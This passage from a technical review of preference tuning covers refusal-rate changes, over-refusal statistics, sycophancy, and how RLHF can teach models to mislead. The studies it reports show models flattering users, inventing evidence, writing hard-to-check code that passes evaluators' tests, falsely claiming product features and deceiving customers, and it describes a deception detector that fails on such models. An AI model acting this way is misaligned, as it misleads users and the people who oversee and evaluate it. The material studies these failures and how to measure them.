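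Razin and colleagues tuned the strength of the SFT term for the highest refusal rate, so the comparison was fair to it. They also normalised the CHES scores by length, so the filter wasn't just selecting pairs with long chosen responses. However, 5% of the training set is only about 18 pairs. At the reported batch size of 32, one pass over them is a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Less training might explain why refusal didn't fall, but not why it rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal fall again.

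Displacement also doesn't fully explain which way refusal moved. Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of two refusals and, separately, on pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases, the chosen responses became less likely and the models refused less often. If probability simply moved from the trained kind of response to the other kind, training on non-refusals should have made the models refuse more.

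Counting the pairs in which both responses were refusals would have given the most useful warning, and this could have been done before training started. Most of the dataset consisted of such pairs, which provided no signal about whether to refuse.

Pairs can also be too easy to tell apart. *More is Less*, a 2025 study of safety training with DPO, found that pairing GPT-4o's responses with the model's own gave a very low training loss but improved safety little. *More is Less* attributes this to superficial differences between the chosen and rejected responses, which even a linear classifier could detect.

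### A near-perfect log and no refusals

Menezes and colleagues trained their model, Manacá, on the kind of preference pair that Razin and colleagues' filter favoured, and still got no refusals. The chosen responses were refusals, and the rejected ones were harmful answers the model had given. Manacá has 1.7 billion parameters and writes Brazilian Portuguese. The team published the results in October 2026, but the run used an earlier generation of the model.

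| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 24 | 153 |
| Chosen reward | About 0 | +0.85 |
| Reward margin | 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 56% | About 100% |
| Held-out harmful requests refused | Not reported | 0 of 16 |

Every training metric in the second round looked healthy, including the positive chosen reward that had distinguished the good runs in Tang's customer-service experiments. With β at 0.1, a chosen reward of +0.85 means the refusals gained 8.5 nats of log-probability, making them about 4,900 times as likely as before. The rejected answers lost only about 1.8 nats.

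This can leave the model's behaviour unchanged because teacher forcing scores each token of the refusal as if the model had already written the ones before it. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens, and the untuned model starts its answer with the first of them 0.1% of the time. If the 8.5 nats are spread evenly, each token gains 0.28 nats, and the first token's probability rises to 0.13%. The model is then much more likely to continue the refusal once it has started, but it still almost never starts. If 6.5 of the 8.5 nats went to the first token instead, its probability would rise to about 67%. The chosen reward would be +0.85 in both cases.

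Menezes and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that the margin compares two given sequences, while the model's first token determines what it writes next. The explanation fits their numbers, but they don't report the gain at each token, which would test it directly.

The sample is also tiny. With no refusals in 16 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from zero to about 19%, so DPO could have produced an improvement too small for this test to detect, but a large one is very unlikely. The model was capable of refusing, since supervised fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, later brought the second-generation model's refusal rate to 97.2% on 218 harmful prompts, with 9.2% over-refusal on 184 harmless ones.

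### What the first few tokens determine

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's safety training depends on the opening of its response. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then took base models, which had no safety training, and had them continue a response that began "I apologize, but I cannot". This opening reduced the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. The base models had already learned from ordinary text what tends to follow such words, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by making the opening more likely.

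To see whether it had worked that way, Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, writes the same measurement as

$$\overline{D}(k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{(x,y)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of responses that reach position $k$. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning produces this pattern because a policy that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the start of a harmful answer, and so gets little training on how to stop partway through one.

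Unlike a total, a curve of likelihood by position would reveal a case like Manacá's, if the refusals had become more likely only after their opening words. It also distinguishes a model that has changed only its opening words from one that has become less likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, even if the two models refuse at the same rate.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the second property by averaging the fall in log-probability at each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 nats per token, and a version trained in stages lowered it by 9.0. A fall of 9 nats makes a token about 8,000 times less likely. Damage to the model's general fluency could also cause such a fall, so an engineer should repeat the measurement on harmless text. *SAVeR$^2$* compared the two kinds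 of text using KL divergence, and found that its training changed the model throughout its responses to safety prompts but very little on general ones.

All of these curves are computed on fixed text, so they show where the model's probabilities changed but not how often its own responses will be affected. A DPO run could also log the total probability of common refusal openings on held-out harmful and harmless prompts. This takes little compute, requires no sampling, and would probably have exposed Manacá's problem. However, it would miss refusals with unusual openings and count responses that begin by refusing but then help.

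### Similar logs, different losses of refusal

Preference tuning can also reduce refusal when the data have little to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, July 2026) found that the size of this reduction depended on the data used at the end of pretraining, even though the model's behaviour before DPO showed no sign of this.

They started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that was partway through training, after 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table compares the web and safety copies. Its last row comes from one seed, and the other rows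 are averages over three.

| | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate after SFT | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Refusal lost during DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Gain in held-out margin | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Approximate KL divergence per token | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Relative change in weights | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The safety copy's refusal rate started slightly lower than the other model's and fell by a quarter less. Margin and accuracy were nearly the same for both models. The KL estimate was about 10% lower for the safety copy, consistent with its smaller loss of refusal, but an engineer with only one model would have nothing to compare it with. The absolute values are more alarming than the differences, because both models' refusal rates fell by at least 24 points while held-out accuracy was at chance and the margin hardly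 moved.

Refusal fell most on XSTest, whose harmful prompts resemble harmless ones. It fell 51.9 points for the web copy and 35.7 for the safety copy. On AdvBench, whose requests are more blatant, it fell 11.7 and 8.4 points. An average over blatant prompts could therefore hide most of the drop in refusal.

The order of the pretraining data mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained copies on both safety text and filtered web text, and refusal fell less on all three benchmarks when the safety text came last. On AdvBench, it fell 2.6 points when the safety text came last and 12.7 when it came first. After reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the web and safety copies both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. The task reward, like the DPO margin, did not reveal this difference.

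The safety copy kept more refusals, but it also declined more harmless requests, so some of what the web copy lost was over-refusal. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were. The effect also faded as the added text became a smaller share of pretraining. For a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, the same 500 million tokens of safety text reduced the loss of refusals by only about half a point. For larger models, the practical lesson is that two models that pass the same tests before DPO may respond to it differently.

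Zbib and colleagues saw models respond differently even when half of the preference pairs were about refusing harmful requests. They applied one DPO recipe to four models that had already learned to refuse through SFT:

| Model | Refusal rate before → after DPO | Over-refusal before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
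| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

After preference tuning, three models refused fewer harmful and harmless requests, while Llama refused more of both. If 1% of its users' requests are harmful, Llama would decline about three more harmful requests and about 920 more harmless ones in every 10,000 than before tuning. The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two, so Llama is the success by that measure.

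All four models had the same ratio of helpful examples to refusals in SFT, but Zbib and colleagues didn't fully equalise the amount of training, so the differences may not come from the base models. Llama's result also varied widely with another version of the preference data, where over-refusal ended at 29.5% in one run and 74.8% in another. The two runs were labelled with different data orders, but each order had only one run and the software reshuffled the data, so the order may not be the cause.

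An engineer could make such a log more informative by plotting the margin separately for harmful and harmless prompts, since the two can move in opposite directions without the average showing it. Sampling responses from the model at several checkpoints and measuring how often it refuses each kind of prompt is more reliable, and would have caught the losses in Lu and colleagues' runs during training.

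### Perfect refusal rates with unreadable refusals

A model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts can fail to show that it can't refuse intelligibly. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on safety data in Hausa, a major West African language. They tested five versions on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and used Gemini to judge the responses. Their quality score is an average over the harmful prompts, with one point for a well-written response and half a point for a mediocre one.

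| Version | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 human-corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| SFT, with 7,000 machine-translated examples added | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 |

The refusal rate was perfect before any training, because the judge counted every response that wasn't harmful as a refusal. When asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, the untuned model rambled about the shop. It was safe in that it couldn't write Hausa well enough to help. It might become dangerous if its Hausa improved, and the refusal rate doesn't show whether it would then refuse such requests.

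SFT taught the model to write recognisable refusals but also made it decline many harmless requests. DPO removed most of that over-refusal, along with nearly all of the gain in quality. Lemofouet and colleagues argue that this happened because DPO rewards the difference between two responses and does not reward fluent writing. Their explanation is plausible, given how far DPO can lower the likelihood of well-written chosen responses.

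But a simpler explanation is worth checking, which is that the evaluation could have loaded the DPO weights without the SFT weights underneath. That would produce similar results. Both DPO versions had nearly the same over-refusal and quality scores as the untuned model, and in one example both answered a Hausa question in Chinese, as the untuned model did. The scores also come from a single AI judge whose command of Hausa is uncertain, although that is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop.

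Measuring the log-likelihood of fluent Hausa refusals on held-out examples after SFT and again after DPO would help separate these explanations. If it fell gradually during training, DPO was probably damaging the model's ability to write Hausa. If it stayed high in the log while the evaluated model wrote gibberish, the problem is more likely in how the software loaded the model or sampled from it.

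## Honesty after preference tuning

People can usually recognise a refusal just by reading it, but recognising a false statement requires knowing or checking the facts, which the people and models that label preference data often can't do. Nobody has shown that any metric in a standard preference-tuning log predicts how honest the finished model will be.

Honesty also covers several properties that training can change separately:

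| Property | Example of a failure | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: claims match the facts | The model says Sydney is the capital of Australia | Check the model's answers against known facts |
| Calibration: confidence matches accuracy | The model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence | Compare confidence with accuracy over many questions |
| Avoiding sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user | The model says Canberra until the user suggests Sydney | Ask the same questions with and without the user's opinion |
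| Avoiding misleading persuasion | The model invents evidence that convinces people the answer is Sydney | Count how often people accept its wrong answers |

### When raters prefer the wrong answer

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, describe raters who prefer a polished answer naming Sydney to a brief one naming Canberra. Suppose 70% of raters do so. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the wrong answer a reward 0.85 higher, since $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by

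$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 4{,}800$$

If Canberra and Sydney were the only two responses and the reference model gave Canberra 95% of the time, the ideal policy would give Sydney 99.6% of the time.

The log of this run would look healthy. The loss would fall, the margin would grow, and the policy would rank the pair as most raters did. Held-out pairs labelled by the same raters would confirm the result. The metrics would be correct, because they measure agreement with the labels, which mark the response containing the error as the better one.

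*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of this problem. Five AI assistants of the time were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimising responses against the preference models sometimes made the responses less truthful.

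More recent evidence suggests that the bias in preference data is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so a measure that only counts agreement would mistake some good answers for sycophancy.

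A small bias in the labels can still have a large effect. If raters choose the more agreeable response 52% of the time, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that response by 2.2 with a β of 0.1, and by about 3,000 with a β of 0.01. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy. But the effect would be hard to detect from pairwise accuracy, because even a model that had learned the bias perfectly would agree with only 52% of the labels on such pairs.

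### Answers that evaluators wrongly accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF made a model's answers harder for people to judge. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on test cases they wrote.

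The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for the reading task with PPO, using two reward models. One was a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The other was fitted to human judgements of arguments about this kind of question. For programming, they trained a 7B DeepSeek model and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

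| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it shows that the model's wrong answers became more convincing. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

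The tuned reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's hidden states. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A detector validated on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore be useless as a training metric for ordinary runs.

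Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The training software had cut the reading passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models never received the passages, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

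They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in their replication of the original setup. The reward rose in both runs, so the reward curve alone could not have shown which model was learning to answer the questions.

Missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or correct the other two settings, although they found that about 30% of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

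The original study still shows that human approval can rise without any gain in correctness when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is poor evidence of how much a well-designed RLHF run misleads people. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for true correctness improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

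On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

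The tests before launch had mostly looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations included mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran an A/B test that compared a small number of users' ratings, preferences and usage of the new model with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and decided to trust the positive user results over the testers' impressions.

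OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

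Changing the weights on two rewards can lead a model to favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main reward gives an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-rating reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest response scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The total reward would rise during training in both cases. An engineer who logged the two rewards separately would see the main one fall in the second case.

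OpenAI's account includes no training curves, so it doesn't show whether the training logs contained any warning signs. The changes OpenAI announced concern evaluation before launch. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to an early trial. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or hallucination, even when A/B results look good.

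### Claims, beliefs and confidence

Training for user satisfaction can also make a model contradict information it has been given. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The user wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant was told about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, using an AI judge to classify its claims.

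| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent or unsuitable | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The tuned model more often confirmed features that products had, so an evaluation containing only such products would show an improvement. But it also became far more likely to claim that a product had a feature when there was no evidence or when the evidence contradicted the claim.

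To compare these claims with the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of the first answer token as its degree of belief. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it claims so. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. An index near 0 can mean either that the model reports its beliefs or that it systematically says the opposite, so the sign of $r$ is needed as well. The index is also undefined for a model that always makes the same claim, which is the direction in which this training pushed the assistant.

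Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, and did not make it much more confused about what was true. This depends on the first-token probability being a fair measure of belief. It also leaves open whether the model is well calibrated, which requires comparing its confidence with the facts. A common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

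$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Preference tuning could worsen calibration even with correct labels. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers, gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on each, and is right on 70 of them, so its calibration error is zero. If training widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by 2 nats, the preferred answer's probability rises to 94.5%. The model still gets 70 questions right, but its calibration error is now 0.245. One possible cause is the squeezing effect, which gives extra probability to a model's most likely output. A fall in logged entropy could show that the model had become more certain, but not whether its certainty was justified.

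### Following honesty through training

Some studies from 2026 measure honesty at several points in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether summaries stay faithful to their source. It collects varied summaries from the final model, then scores them with the base model and with the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Because every model scores the same text, any change in the scores must come from a change in the model's preference between faithful and unfaithful summaries.

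This is more relevant to honesty than an ordinary margin because it compares faithful text with unfaithful text. But it is still teacher-forced scoring, and a checkpoint that scores the faithful summary higher might write neither summary. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* also reports how often four models' summaries are faithful at each stage. An engineer could use both measurements to check whether the scores change before the model's summaries do.

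*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports training curves and deception rates. In one scenario, a customer is owed a card refund because a charging station arrived without its adapter. Llama 3.1 8B lied to the customer before training, but after SFT aimed at honesty, it issued the refund without making a false claim.

The overall changes were much less clear. The model deceived customers in 21% of cases at the start, 17% or 18% after honesty-directed training, and 23% to 25% after SFT or DPO directed at business goals. Honesty-directed DPO changed the rate by −4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +12. The study plots the DPO loss, but the change in behaviour is too uncertain to test whether the loss curve predicts it.

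Mahadik and colleagues compared a larger sample of DPO runs on seven static benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For the 4B model, the correlations between low validation loss and good scores on the seven benchmarks averaged 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.08. One of seven values can't be more than 2.45 standard deviations from their average, so the correlation for TruthfulQA must lie between about −0.1 and 0.35, which is too weak to justify choosing a run by its validation loss.

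At the other four sizes, the average correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.38, but the standard deviations were 0.34 or more, so we can infer almost nothing about TruthfulQA in particular from the averages. Even a strong correlation would have been limited evidence about honesty, because TruthfulQA was one of the benchmarks scored on supplied answers instead of the model's own text.

### Preference pairs labelled for factual accuracy

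If raters' mistakes make the margin uninformative about truth, labelling the pairs by factual accuracy might help. Chaduvula and colleagues did this with a variant of DPO called F-DPO. They used GPT-4o-mini to mark each response in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated (containing invented or incorrect claims). When the chosen response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped them. They also had a language model insert plausible errors into correct responses to create more pairs.

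They tested F-DPO on seven models. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
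| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. In two of those, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B, the average factuality score also rose slightly, so an engineer tracking only the average would have missed the increase in hallucination. F-DPO did better than standard DPO for every model and better than the starting model for all but Gemma 2 2B.

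GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the models may have learned to meet its particular standard of accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which doesn't depend on this judge, F-DPO raised Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on questions with one correct choice from 50.0% to 58.5%. That makes a real improvement in truthfulness more plausible, although this test also scores supplied answers rather than ones the model writes.

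These results support training on factual labels. Whether the logged margin becomes a better guide to truthfulness is a separate question, and F-DPO's loss makes it harder to answer. If $m$ is the margin before multiplying by β, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 if both responses have the same label. The main experiments used a λ of 100. With β at 0.1, a factual response that has gained 50 nats on a hallucinated one still has a sigmoid factor of 0.993, compared with 0.0067 under standard DPO. The loss therefore keeps pushing such pairs much further apart, and a larger margin than in a DPO run would partly reflect the choice of λ.

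An average over all pairs would also mix different kinds of preference. When both responses are factual or both are hallucinated, their order still depends on the original labels, which may reflect style. An engineer should plot $m$ separately for held-out pairs with one factual and one hallucinated response. That curve would at least show whether the model separates accurate from inaccurate text.

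The margin on held-out factual pairs could still rise for the wrong reason. For example, a model might learn to recognise the style of the inserted errors without getting better at avoiding its own. Chaduvula and colleagues compare the accuracy of finished models but don't show that the margin predicts accuracy. Researchers could test this by training many models on the same factual pairs and comparing each model's margin on held-out pairs with the share of false claims in its answers to new questions. The held-out pairs should include some whose errors the model made itself, and people should check the answers against sources instead of relying on the judge that labelled the training data.

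## Generalisation to new prompts and tasks

Engineers usually make a held-out set by splitting one preference dataset at random, so both parts share the same topics, labellers and response writers. Tests of generalisation can depart from the training data in several ways:

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same source | Only the individual pairs | Score pairs that training skipped |
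| New prompts | The subject or type of request | Tune on Reddit summaries, test on news summaries |
| New response styles | The wording or the writer of the responses | Keep the prompts but paraphrase the responses |
| New settings | What the model is being used to do | Tune on chat, test an agent that can send emails |

An ordinary held-out margin measures performance only on new pairs from the same source, and if the data is split carelessly, the pairs may not really be new. When an annotator ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 resulting pairs. If the software splits these data pair by pair, nearly every held-out pair will consist of responses the model has already trained on. Assigning all of a prompt's pairs to either the training set or the held-out set avoids this.

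### The implicit reward on other datasets

DPO's implicit reward can rank any two responses, so researchers can test it like a separate reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

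On held-out pairs from the same source, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, effectively a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate more than 90% of the time, though the implicit reward was only about 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most.

Lin and colleagues then tested new prompts and new response styles separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new response styles, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama 3 8B models write the responses. The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both tests.

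The difference also affected what a tuned model wrote. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. After ordinary DPO, Gemma 2B beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that the implicit reward's weaker ranking of unfamiliar responses leads to worse responses from the tuned model.

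### Reliance on particular words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to how the two kinds of model compute a reward. A separate reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden state at the end of a response. If training changes only that layer, one step on a preference pair changes the score of another response $y$ in proportion to

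$$h_y \cdot (h_w - h_l)$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. After training on "Yes" over "No", the score of "Sure" rises if its hidden state is closer to that of "Yes".

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers others. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "Sure" 0.3, "No" 0.2 and "Never" 0.1. A training step raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probability of "Yes" rises to 0.70 and that of "No" falls to 0.05, but the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" both fall by 0.45 nats. The model has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" but not to prefer "Sure" to "Never" any more than before. Razin and colleagues prove that for one-token responses, with the hidden states fixed, the accuracy of the implicit reward on unseen tokens stays at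 50%.

They also trained whole networks, using four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four expressions of agreement, and the rejected ones were four expressions of disagreement. On new prompts with the same eight responses, both kinds of reward model scored 100%. When the responses were paraphrased, the separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, ranking disagreement above agreement almost every time. A validation set with new prompts but the same responses would not have revealed this failure.

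Razin and colleagues also trained six larger sets of reward models, based on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, on two public datasets:

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
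| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH results are the clearest warning about held-out accuracy. The implicit reward correctly ranked 97% of pairs from the same source but did little better than chance on another set of mathematics problems. However, the implicit reward trained on chat beat the separate reward model by 10 points on mathematics and code. Reliance on particular words doesn't explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. Lin and colleagues didn't study code or reasoning, so the two sets of results are compatible.

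Larger gaps between scores didn't mean more accurate rankings either. On mathematics and code, the separate reward models trained on chat data scored responses further apart than the implicit rewards did, relative to the spread of each model's scores, but ranked them less accurately.

A model that ranks responses well on new prompts may still be unable to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes through a network of points. The chosen route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but the model produced no correct routes.

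A theorem in the same work shows how this can happen. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward of every correct answer can exceed that of every incorrect one by 1 while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the tuned model may find one only once in 45 million.

### How well the training pairs cover the target task

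Some preference datasets contain little information about the comparisons that matter in use. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. Let $f$ and $g$ be two scoring functions that a reward model could learn, and let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the responses in a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

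$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{target responses}}[f - g]}$$

where the variance is taken over responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. The top of the fraction measures how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs, and the bottom measures how much they disagree about responses on the target task. If two functions agree on the training pairs but disagree on the target task, the data can't show which one is right, and connectivity is close to zero.

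Suppose a reward model can score responses only on tone and correctness, and each has a variance of 1 on the target task. In the training pairs, the average squared difference is 4 for tone and 0.01 for correctness, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The ratio is 4 for functions that differ only in how they score tone and 0.01 for those that differ only in how they score correctness, so connectivity is 0.01. A reward model could use tone to separate these training pairs by wide margins and still score correctness badly.

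Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea by fitting a linear layer to fixed hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested every reward model on UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
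| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

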